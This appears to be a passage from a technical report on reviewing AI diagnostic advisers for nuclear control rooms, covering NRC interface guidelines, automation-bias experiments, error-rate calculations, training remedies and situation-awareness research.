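| Limits | Always names a fault | Color code for current reliability, and a notice when the fault is unfamiliar | 9.1-9, 9.7-6 |
| Status | Last result stays on the screen | Time of the latest update, and a notice if the data stop | 9.1-3, 9.2-4 |
| Procedure | Opens over the current display | Number, revision and entry conditions, and opens when an operator selects it | 8.1.1-1, 8.2.1-4, 9.3-10 |
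| Operator's response | "Accept" button only | Options to question, reject or hide the suggestion | 8.2.1-5, 9.3-1, 9.3-6 |
| Record | New result replaces the old one | Earlier suggestions available to view and print | 9.7-8, 9.7-9 |

On Screen A, a supervisor who doubted the diagnosis would have to search the panels for evidence while the new procedure covered part of the old display. On Screen B, the supervisor could see that the diagnosis depends mostly on one radiation monitor and ask an operator to read another. The supervisor could also see that one entry condition is false and stay in the current procedure.

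Screen B's compliance would depend partly on its software. If the software based its diagnosis on physical rules, as PRODIAG does, the screen could list the rules used and satisfy guidelines 9.7-3 and 9.7-7. If the software used a neural network, the applicant could show only an estimate of which readings mattered to the diagnosis. That estimate would serve much the same purpose but would not match the guidelines' wording, so the applicant would have to justify the difference.

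Screen B also has a drawback, because it gives the crew more to read. In the first minutes of a transient, they may look only at the fault's name and the percentage. For this reason, the guidelines call for lengthy explanations to appear only on request, but a crew in a hurry may never request them. Meeting every guideline would therefore not show that crews catch more wrong diagnoses with Screen B than with Screen A, so the applicant would have to test that.

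If the developers had mislabeled some training runs, Screen B could also show a wrong diagnosis alongside healthy sensors, familiar conditions and high confidence. Its explanation would correctly identify the readings that led to the wrong answer. Interface guidelines can help the crew check a diagnosis, but they can't make up for poor training data.

### How Brookhaven derived the automation guidelines

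Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, developed the automation guidelines with the NRC. The NRC develops such guidance in four steps. It finds out what reviewers need, builds a technical basis and writes the guidance, sends it for peer review, and publishes it in agency documents.

O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, describe the second step. They began with what they call a characterization, which is a list of the features of automation that affect human performance. To make it, they looked at automated systems in several new plant designs and in other industries. They settled on six features:

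- *level*, from manual to fully automatic;
- *function*, such as monitoring, situation assessment or response planning;
- *process*, meaning how the system turns inputs into results;
- *mode*, meaning different ways of doing the same job;
- *flexibility*, or whether the division of work can change;
- *reliability*.

The researchers then reviewed studies of how these features affect people. Most existing human-factors standards had little on automation, apart from a Federal Aviation Administration design guide, so the researchers relied on handbook chapters, research papers and operating experience from nuclear and other industries. From these sources, they drew general principles, such as that operators should understand what the automation can do and be able to take over if it fails. They used the principles and the research to write guidelines on seven topics.

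Support systems were not one of the seven topics, though the team mentioned them as an example of automation applied to situation assessment. The nine guidelines in Section 9.7, which are the most relevant to an AI adviser, still cite only the 1994 report, although the rest of Section 9 received a newer research basis. In the first volume of that report, *Advanced Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline*, O'Hara (1994) was already concerned that new interfaces would change the operator's overall role.

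The 2010 paper points out that reliability is harder to measure for a support system than for a system with one simple task, which matters for an AI adviser. An alarm can miss a real problem or go off without one, and engineers can count both errors. A support system's functions are more complex, so it is harder to decide what to count.

Suppose an adviser names the right fault in 90 of 100 simulated tube leaks. In 8 of those 90 cases it attaches an outdated procedure, and in another 12 of the 90 it gives the right answer only after the reactor has tripped. The adviser is then 90% reliable at naming the fault, 82% at naming it with the current procedure, and 70% at doing both in time to help. A green code on the screen could stand for any of these figures. The applicant should say which one it used, and the last is probably the most useful to a crew.

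### Testing the guidance against adaptive automation

The NRC has already checked whether its guidance could handle a newer kind of automation, called adaptive automation, which changes how much work the machine does while it is running. For example, the software could take over less urgent tasks when operators are busy and hand work back in quiet periods so that they keep their skills. An operator can make the change, or a trigger such as a plant measurement or signs of a heavy workload can cause it automatically. Automatic changes save operators effort, but operators may not notice them.

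In *Adaptive Automation* (RIL-2020-05), O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research, consulted experts and visited a company developing adaptive automation systems. They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. Limited research also suggested that it helped operators recognize and recover from automation failures. The systems worked better when they followed the kind of etiquette crew members use with each other. Designers and reviewers had little guidance specific to adaptive automation.

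A companion letter, RIL-2020-06, examined that gap. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, compared the criteria in NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 with the features of adaptive automation. They put the guidance into three categories:

- sufficient as it stands;
- sufficient at a high level, but in need of more detail for reviewers;
- insufficient without additional guidance.

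The researchers compared documents with a list of features and did not review an applicant's actual system. They concluded that the guidance was sufficient for some matters, including how operators monitor adaptive systems and detect failures, and general evaluation and validation, but not for the features that make adaptive automation different, such as the possible divisions of work and the triggers for switching between them. The guidance on function allocation was also insufficient.

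The gaps remained even though NUREG-0700 already had five guidelines specifically for adaptive automation, in Section 9.6, and reviewers could also use the rest of Section 9, the general display guidelines and Appendix B. Learned systems have no section of their own, so a similar study would probably find at least as many gaps for them.

Some of the findings apply to an AI adviser. As with any automation, operators need to see its status and know when it has stopped working, and the general guidance on testing also applies. The finding about failure detection applies only in part. A status display can show operators that the adviser has frozen or lost its data, but it will not reveal a confident wrong diagnosis, which looks the same as a right one.

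The findings about triggers mostly do not apply, because the example adviser always does the same share of the work. They would apply if its share changed with the crew's workload, for example if it showed three candidate faults in quiet periods and only one during a transient. The evidence that adaptive automation improves performance does not show that an AI adviser would. The etiquette finding is worth testing on advisers, since a suggestion that appears while the supervisor is reading out a procedure step could be as disruptive as an interruption from a colleague.

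The method also applies to an adviser based on a neural network. The ratings below illustrate this by applying the three categories to the guidelines in Section 9.7. They are not NRC findings.

| Guideline | Rating | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7-1, understandable logic | Sufficient at a high level | A way to test whether operators understand enough to judge the advice |
| 9.7-2, choice of strategy | Does not apply if there is only one | Nothing |
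| 9.7-3, explanation | Insufficient | A substitute for rules, and a check that it reflects the actual calculation |
| 9.7-4, level of detail | Sufficient | Nothing |
| 9.7-5, certainty | Sufficient at a high level | Evidence that the figure matches actual accuracy, fault by fault |
| 9.7-6, limits | Sufficient at a high level | Tests with faults missing from the training data |
| 9.7-7, rules used | Insufficient | A record of the inputs and model version behind each result |
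| 9.7-8, earlier exchanges | Sufficient | Nothing |
| 9.7-9, printed record | Sufficient at a high level | The model version and any documents the software retrieved |

On this reading, only two of the nine fail outright, both because they depend on explicit rules. Four others cover the right subject but would not help a reviewer tell a good answer from a poor one.

### Do learned systems need new criteria?

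One argument for keeping the present guidelines is that operators need much the same things from any adviser, including its reasons, its limits and a way to reject its suggestions, and NUREG-0700 already covers these. When the detailed guidelines don't cover an unfamiliar interface well, reviewers can evaluate it using the high-level principles in Appendix A. Where research has shown that a subject matters but has not supported detailed guidelines, Appendix B lists considerations for reviewers to take up case by case. The criteria aren't binding, so an applicant can explain why its neural network has no rules to show and offer something else.

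There is also little evidence on which to base new criteria. The NRC's method calls for a technical basis, but few published studies have tested an AI adviser with licensed operators. A detailed rule written now, such as a minimum confidence for displaying a diagnosis, might do harm. With a 90% threshold, the crew would not see a correct diagnosis that the software rated at 87%, and a developer could meet the rule by making the software overconfident.

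The case for new criteria is that a general principle gives a reviewer too little guidance. Higgins and colleagues note that knowing what questions to ask is a vital part of a design review, and that reviewers usually take those questions from the NRC's guidance. A reviewer who followed Section 9.7 would ask whether the screen shows certainty, and the applicant could point to the 87% displayed there. But the guideline would not prompt the reviewer to ask whether that figure was well calibrated, or whether the test behind it had included far too many tube ruptures. Reviewers working case by case could also treat similar systems differently, because one might think of those questions and another might not.

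The case for a limited set of new criteria seems stronger than the case for either extreme. The 1994 guidelines have aged badly where they name a technique, such as rules or certainty factors, and well where they describe something the operator needs. New criteria could follow the second pattern and leave out numerical thresholds until research supports them. For example:

1. The applicant shows how often the adviser is right at each level of confidence, separately for each important fault.
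2. The display shows any other serious fault that the readings do not rule out.
3. The applicant tests the adviser with faults that were missing from its training data, and reports how many it wrongly named as familiar ones.
4. Tests confirm that the explanation on the screen reflects what the software actually used.
5. Operators can tell approved procedure text from text that a language model has written.
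6. Before a new model version goes into service, operators learn which diagnoses may change.

A display that listed every possible fault would be no help, so the designers could limit the second item to faults that need a different procedure and would become dangerous if the crew treated them as the leading fault. For a suspected tube leak, the list might include a stuck relief valve but would leave out a slowly drifting level meter.

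Formal guidance may take years. Brookhaven presented its automation research in 2010, but Revision 3 did not come out until 2020. The NRC could move faster by publishing a list of questions for reviewers before it has enough research for full guidelines. Even before then, an applicant could add criteria like these to its own style guide, which NRC staff can review, and collect the evidence while designing the screen. Finding out after installation that nobody kept the test results for each fault would be much more expensive.

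## Do operators follow wrong advice?

Trained people do follow wrong advice, and in some experiments about half did. The best evidence comes from engineering students who diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system with an automated adviser. A reactor crew has more training, works as a team and follows written procedures, so its error rate could be quite different. The experiments are more useful for explaining how the mistake happens and which precautions reduce it than for estimating how often a crew would make it.

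Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they act on the machine's wrong advice. A crew using the example adviser would make an omission error if it overlooked a small feedwater leak because the screen showed nothing. It would make a commission error if it opened the tube-leak procedure because the screen displayed "tube leak, 87%" when the actual fault was a stuck-open relief valve. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues study both errors at an especially risky moment, the first failure after a long run of correct operation.

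### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer monitoring a simulated flight with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates did a simplified version of a pilot's monitoring work. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, a computer announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the computer could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

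Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Skitka reports that students averaged 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events with the computer and 83.7 without it. The computer helped on the 88 events it got right, but the unaided students did better on the 12 it got wrong. More than half of the errors its users made were on those 12 events. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true for those 12 events but not overall.

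Doubting the computer gave the students only limited protection against its wrong instructions. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Those who thought it gave bad instructions more often tended to make fewer commission errors.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated process plant

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task closer to control-room work. Fifty-six engineering students learned to supervise a space capsule's life-support system, in which valves could leak, block or stick open and sensors could fail. When a warning light came on, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure steady in the meantime. Checking a diagnosis usually took two to four readings, each opened with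 a mouse click. The hardest faults also required a test action.

Fourteen students worked without an adviser. The other 42 used one of three versions of the adviser. The first only named the fault, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student agreed. The researchers warned these 42 students that the adviser was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The adviser was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

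Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) accepted the wrong advice. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an adviser identified it correctly. But when the adviser was right, its users diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group.

The acceptance rate was 43% for the version that only named the fault, 50% for the one that recommended actions and 36% for the one that carried them out. With 14 students per version, these are differences of one or two people. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the problem. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the example adviser would be safer if it named a fault without proposing a procedure.

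| Experiment | Participants | Adviser | Followed wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated flight | 80 undergraduates, half with the computer | Right on 88 of 100 events | 65% of wrong instructions | Missed 41% of unannounced events, against 3% without the computer |
| Skitka, one- and two-person crews | 144 students in 96 crews | Six missed events and six wrong instructions | 54% of wrong instructions | No unaided group |
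| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 56 engineering students | 18 right diagnoses, then a wrong one | 43% of users | 1 of 14 unaided students got the fault wrong |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 engineering students | 5 or 20 right diagnoses before the final wrong one | 20%, or 5% of those who had already seen it fail | No unaided group |

None of these participants was a licensed reactor operator. The rates also vary a lot, even for similar tasks. In two earlier experiments with nearly the same life-support simulation, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% did in the other. A licensee could not simply take a rate for its own crews from this table.

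### Checking without noticing

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings clearly contradicted it. The other seven had skipped part of the check. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the adviser's wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted it. Six of them had not fully checked it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but it was much lower than normal. Only one student accepted the diagnosis knowing that the readings contradicted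 it.

These results fit a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey treated most automation bias as a problem of attention that depends on the person, the situation and the machine. On this view, people put less effort into checking because the adviser has been right so far, and the habit grows stronger when nothing bad happens as a result. They rarely weigh the evidence and decide to trust the computer over it.

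A written scenario in Skitka's report gave a similar result. Sixty-one students imagined that they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant. Some were told that the computer reported the core was overheating while the gauges looked normal, and others were told that the gauges showed overheating while the computer reported normal conditions. With both sources described on the page, the students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source called for shutting down the reactor. Perhaps a wrong suggestion to act would mislead a crew more easily than a wrong all-clear, although the students didn't face the consequences of a real shutdown.

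A reviewer should therefore be wary of software logs as evidence of checking. Of the 18 students, 11 opened all the necessary readings but failed to take in what they meant, and a log would have shown only that they opened them.

### Evidence from nuclear operators and other experts

Experiments with nuclear operators have shown that diagnostic software can help. In 1991, operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway used a Japanese rule-based program called DISKET on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized-water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that DISKET improved their diagnoses. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* also found that people diagnosing faults in a nuclear plant simulation performed better with an aid under some conditions. But average performance can improve even when people perform poorly on the cases where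 the advice is wrong, as in the 1999 flight experiment.

Newer work has the same limitation. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. One of the four groups had an AI adviser, so that the researchers could measure how much it added to other kinds of support. Such an experiment can measure commission errors only if some of the advice is wrong. Few error rates have been published for licensed crews who received wrong diagnoses. Cho and Lee observed in July 2026 that there was still limited discussion of how to present AI diagnoses to operators.

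Evidence from other professions suggests that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online task marketplace for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers gain by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the advice. Studies that used both experts and realistic tasks found much weaker bias, if any.

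Reactor operators have strong reasons to check the advice they get, so they could well follow wrong advice less often than the students did. But radiologists at every level of experience have read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions. Reactor crews also face time pressure and rare faults, and might see hundreds of correct suggestions before a wrong one.

Checking also has to be easy enough that people keep doing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools. It cites a trial with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Manzey and colleagues found a milder effect in students, who made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91% for the hardest, which needed test actions as well as readings. In a control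 room, such a test might be closing a valve to see whether a leak stops. Crews would have the most reason to skip this kind of check, even though they would need it most if the diagnosis were wrong.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also ignore correct advice from a machine. Psychologists call a general reluctance to use automated advice "algorithm aversion." In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both problems in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and a demographically similar group of 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

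In both groups, rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting wrong advice. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The researchers think the cadets' military education and experience with AI may explain this, but they could not prove it because the groups may have differed in other ways. The task was also a short online survey in which mistakes had no consequences. Even so, the results show that a crew may trust advice too little rather than too much.

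A crew that rejects a correct diagnosis still has its procedures and its own judgment, so it may lose only the time the adviser would have saved. That delay could matter a great deal during a tube rupture. If the crew has fixed on the wrong explanation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, rejecting the right one would also prolong the mistake. Trials should therefore count rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice, because a design that made crews distrust all advice would do well if only the second were counted.

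### How often can the adviser be wrong and still help?

The failure-rate formula from the discussion of important human actions also shows how often an adviser can be wrong before it does more harm than good.

*Illustration, with invented numbers.* Working alone, a crew misdiagnoses 5% of faults. It misdiagnoses 1% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. With *q* again as the share of cases in which the adviser is wrong, the adviser helps only if

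(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 60% < 5%

Solving for *q* gives

*q* < (5 − 1) / (60 − 1) = 4/59, or about 6.8%

For 1,000 faults, the expected numbers of misdiagnoses would be:

| Adviser wrong in | After right advice | After wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | – | 50 |
| 2% of cases | 9.8 | 12 | 21.8 |
| 5% of cases | 9.5 | 30 | 39.5 |
| 6.8% of cases | 9.3 | 40.8 | About 50 |
| 10% of cases | 9 | 60 | 69 |

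An adviser that was wrong in 5% of cases would prevent about 10 misdiagnoses, on balance, in every 1,000 faults. But in the 50 cases where it was wrong, the crew would make 30 misdiagnoses, about 12 times the two or three it would have made alone. If those cases included the accidents that matter most to safety, the lower total would offer little reassurance.

The threshold is also lower for a better crew, because the adviser has fewer errors to prevent. If the crew misdiagnosed only 2% of faults without advice and the other numbers stayed the same, the adviser would have to be wrong in fewer than 1.7% of cases to help. Rejecting correct advice also lowers the threshold. If the original crew ignored correct advice half the time, and did no better in those cases than it would alone, its error rate with correct advice would be 3%. The adviser would then have to be wrong in fewer than 3.5% of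 cases, unless the crew became better at rejecting wrong advice.

The same calculation works with Skitka's flight data. On the 88 events the computer handled correctly, students made errors on about 18% without it and 6% with it. On the other 12, they made errors on about 1% without it and 53% with it. At those rates, the computer would have reduced errors overall as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 20% of events. That threshold is much higher than in the illustration because the unaided students made so many errors on ordinary events. A licensed crew with years of practice would make fewer of those errors, so the adviser could help them less.

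The calculation assumes that the crew alone would do as well on the cases the adviser gets wrong as on the cases it gets right. That may be too optimistic, since a failed sensor can mislead both the crew and the adviser. The crew might then often be wrong even without the adviser, so the adviser would cause fewer of the errors.

Making the adviser more accurate can also change how crews respond to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a developer cut the adviser's error rate from 5% to 2% but crews then followed 90% of its wrong suggestions instead of 60%, the total would still fall, from about 4% to 2.8%. But crews would be less likely to catch each mistake, and a licensee that kept using the old 60% figure would underestimate the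 risk.

### Which remedies have measured effects?

The evidence is strongest for letting people experience the adviser's mistakes, and much weaker for several on-screen changes that would be easier to make.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the adviser fail early in its use | 5% accepted a later wrong diagnosis, against 20% | No significant increase in time spent checking |
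| Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand | 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions followed, against 3.8 with ordinary training | A short addition to training |
| Telling people that they must verify | No reliable effect | Not reported |
| Adding the word "Verify" to each message | No effect | Not reported |
| A second crew member | No effect | An extra person |
| Stated reliability figures | People favored the more reliable source in written scenarios | Not measured |

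*Experience of failure.* In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the adviser give half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The first group also made more of the necessary checks before that final failure (97% compared with 92%).

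The groups were small, though, and most of the difference came from the shorter sessions. When the adviser gave only five right diagnoses between its two failures, none of the 22 students who had seen it fail accepted the later mistake, compared with six of the 22 who hadn't. With 20 right diagnoses, two students who had seen it fail accepted the mistake, compared with three who hadn't. The experiment was too small to show whether the protection had faded. But a control-room crew might go years between real failures, so repeating wrong-advice scenarios in simulator training would be safer than relying on one early demonstration.

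Such training could also make crews less willing to follow good advice. The students' stated trust dropped sharply after the first failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly as their trust recovered, which is the combination a licensee would want. The published results don't show how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so a plant would have to measure that separately during training.

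*Instructions and reminders.* Skitka tested several simpler remedies in a second flight experiment, with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed fewer wrong instructions. Students told only that they must verify the computer's instructions did not do reliably better than those with ordinary training. Adding the word "Verify" to every message made no difference.

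None of these remedies reduced omission errors. Alberdi (2009) argues that people often turn to training or new procedures when operators seem to rely too much on a machine, but that these don't address every cause. For the example adviser, keeping the existing alarms and regular panel checks would probably prevent more omissions than an on-screen warning from the adviser, because both still work when the adviser gives no advice.

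The pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. In each pair, one person flew while the other helped monitor the screen and did multiplication problems, and both saw the computer's messages. This is a poor test of the shift technical advisor, who can form a separate view, but it suggests that adding a second person who sees the same suggestion at the same time is not enough to prevent these errors.

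In Skitka's written nuclear scenario, students were given reliability figures for the computer and the gauges, and they were more likely to follow either source when its figure was higher. They did not have to control a plant or look for the evidence. In the flight experiment, students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was not, yet they followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. A confidence figure on the screen may therefore influence a crew that stops to compare it with other evidence, but it will not necessarily make the crew stop. A high figure beside a wrong diagnosis could even discourage checking.

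*Explanations.* Showing the readings behind a diagnosis would make the diagnosis easier to check, which should help with the hardest faults. But 11 students in the first life-support experiment looked at all the evidence they needed and still missed the contradiction, so a crew could likewise read an explanation and not notice that the diagnosis is wrong. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three full-scope simulator studies in which licensed nuclear crews used displays that made automation's activities visible. That automation controlled equipment or carried out procedures. Checking an explanation for a diagnosis is a different task, because the crew has to notice when a convincing reason is wrong.

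One design worth testing would have the operator read aloud the value that best distinguishes the leading diagnosis from its most dangerous alternative. For a suspected tube leak, that might be the radiation reading on the steam side. Reading it aloud would take a few seconds and make it harder to glance at the value without taking it in.

Diagnosing a problem before seeing the advice should protect a crew from adopting the adviser's answer before forming its own. Kahn and colleagues had participants answer before they saw any advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) used the same order, with experts estimating the share of tumor cells on 20 slides first alone and then with AI. This let the researchers count the cases in which someone changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which is a stricter measure than counting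 every wrong answer that matches the advice. But everyone answered first in both experiments, so neither can show how much that order helps. Committing to an answer might also make people more reluctant to accept a correction.

Having crews diagnose the event before they see the AI's advice could slow them down. In the invented example from the 50.59 discussion, crews took 20 minutes to isolate a ruptured steam generator without advice, 17 with right advice and 26 after wrong advice. If crews who diagnosed first always took 20 minutes, they would save time on average only if the AI was wrong in more than a third of cases. Preventing misdiagnoses or keeping the slowest crews within the time limit would be a better reason to diagnose first. Having only the shift technical advisor diagnose first, as suggested earlier, would reduce the delay, provided the crew compared that diagnosis with the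 AI's before taking any action that would be hard to reverse.

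## Do operators lose track of the plant when a machine does part of the diagnosis?

A crew that accepts a correct diagnosis from a machine may be slower to notice a later fault. Suppose the example adviser correctly displays "tube leak, steam generator B" and the crew isolates that generator, but then a relief valve sticks open. If the crew had worked out the leak for themselves, they would have a fair idea of what the pressure and water level should be doing by then, and might notice the deviation sooner than if they had only confirmed the adviser's answer.

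In laboratory experiments, mostly with students, people have often understood a system less well when a machine did more of the work. The few experiments with licensed nuclear crews have not clearly shown the same effect, but they were small, and the automation in them ran plant equipment or helped with procedures instead of diagnosing faults.

### How researchers measure situation awareness

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers stop the simulator without warning, blank the screens and question the operators about the plant. During a tube leak, they might ask whether the pressurizer level is rising, falling or steady, which steam generator is leaking, and whether the reactor is likely to trip in the next five minutes. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation,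 in that order.

Guessing inflates the scores. If every question has three possible answers and an operator gets 60% right, then the share the operator really knows, *k*, is given by

*k* + (1 − *k*)/3 = 0.60

so *k* is only 0.40.

Freezing the simulator also turns the questions into a memory test. An operator who can't recall a pressure but knows which meter shows it would score badly, even though in a control room they could just look at it. Stopping the scenario also interrupts the crew's conversation, and after the first stop operators may start memorizing numbers in case there is another. Some researchers instead ask questions while the simulator runs and the displays are visible, and time the answers, but these questions compete with the operators' other work.

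Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators score things like how well they understood the situation and how much attention it demanded. But an operator who has missed a stuck valve doesn't know it and may give a high rating. When operators rate themselves after the scenario, knowing how it turned out can also affect their scores.

Eye tracking records where operators look and for how long, without interrupting them. It can show that nobody looked at the steam-side radiation monitor, but not how an operator who did look interpreted it. In the life-support experiment, many of the students who were misled had opened the right readings without taking them in.

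Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, try to replace occasional questionnaires with continuous estimates. They identified 11 influences on operators, such as training quality and stress, from 212 event reports at Chinese nuclear plants. They also recorded operators' skin conductance and pupil size during simulator trials of a steam generator tube rupture. Their neural network predicted SART scores with an average error of 13.8%, or about 3 points for an operator whose own rating was 20. But these scores are operators' ratings of their own awareness, so an accurate prediction for an operator who is confident and wrong would be a high score.

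Researchers also disagree about whether any of these measures predict performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept of situation awareness against critics who call it invalid, and disputes an analysis that found only weak links between awareness scores and performance. Some experiments have found that people with better awareness take over faster after an automation problem. Recording awareness and performance separately is safest, because a crew can understand the plant well and still act too late, or follow a procedure to a safe result without knowing what went wrong.

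### The lumberjack effect

The main hypothesis is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Under this hypothesis, people perform better and with less effort when a working machine does more of the task. When the machine fails, they perform worse than people who had less help, partly because they have lost track of what was happening.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch that covered 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the results correlated with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no consistent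 pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the hypothesis, but the average for awareness is barely statistically significant. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The correlations also don't show how large the losses were, because the team worked from rankings. A one-second delay and a one-minute delay would count the same if both were statistically significant.

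The awareness figure is also hard to interpret because the team combined direct measures such as SAGAT with errors they counted as signs of lost awareness, such as missing an unannounced fault or following wrong advice. In some experiments, the "lower awareness" may therefore be automation bias rather than a separate problem.

Recovery seemed to suffer most when automation went beyond analyzing information and began to choose actions. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both from the Berlin group that ran the life-support experiments. The example adviser does both, because naming a fault is analysis and proposing a procedure is choosing an action. Leaving out the procedure might therefore help crews recover, but two experiments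 with the same kind of participants and task are weak evidence for that.

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and none of the experiments used licensed nuclear crews. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such data can support design decisions for complex workplaces at all.

### What happened with nuclear crews

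Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, which runs the Halden simulators, could test the hypothesis against older nuclear data. In the central experiment, at Halden in 2002, eight licensed crews of three worked through test procedures for a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of help from a computerized procedure system. Every crew worked in all four conditions, and a valve failed to close in every scenario.

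Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. They found no significant effect on workload or on how crews dealt with the failure. But operators rated cooperation with the automation as worse at higher degrees of automation, and reported more trouble staying involved in the task.

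Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a slide presentation, set this experiment beside three others.

| Experiment | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halden, 1998 | Experts sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were | Calculations from the simulator's records could support almost any sorting |
| France, 2002 | People worked alone with different degrees of procedure automation | More efficient routine work; no effect on awareness, workload or handling of failures |
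| Halden, 2002 | Eight licensed crews, four degrees of procedure automation | Higher awareness; no significant effect on workload or handling of failures |
| Halden, 2009 | Automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed | 17 probable cases of operators losing touch, but not the expected loss of performance |

The French experiment is weak evidence about crews. The slides describe its participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, and nobody had to use the procedure system. The 2009 experiment came closest to the conditions in which the hypothesis predicts trouble, with automation running much of the plant. But the researchers also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, so the effect of automation is hard to isolate. The 1998 result raises the more basic problem that a rule relating the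 degree of automation to awareness is hard to apply to a real job if experts can't agree on a calculation of how automated that job is.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues agree that experiments with real operators are badly needed but don't accept this one as a proper test. Their most important objection is that the hypothesis is about automation that stops working or makes mistakes, whereas at Halden the relief valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Other researchers count a fault in the equipment around an automated system as a realistic automation failure, so the objection depends partly on how "automation failure" is defined.

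This distinction matters for an AI adviser. The Halden crews faced something like a plant malfunction during which the adviser keeps working. Their results give some reason to think that help from a computer needn't make such an event harder to handle. The results provide little evidence about how a crew would cope if its adviser stopped working partway through the event, or if the crew had been following a wrong diagnosis.

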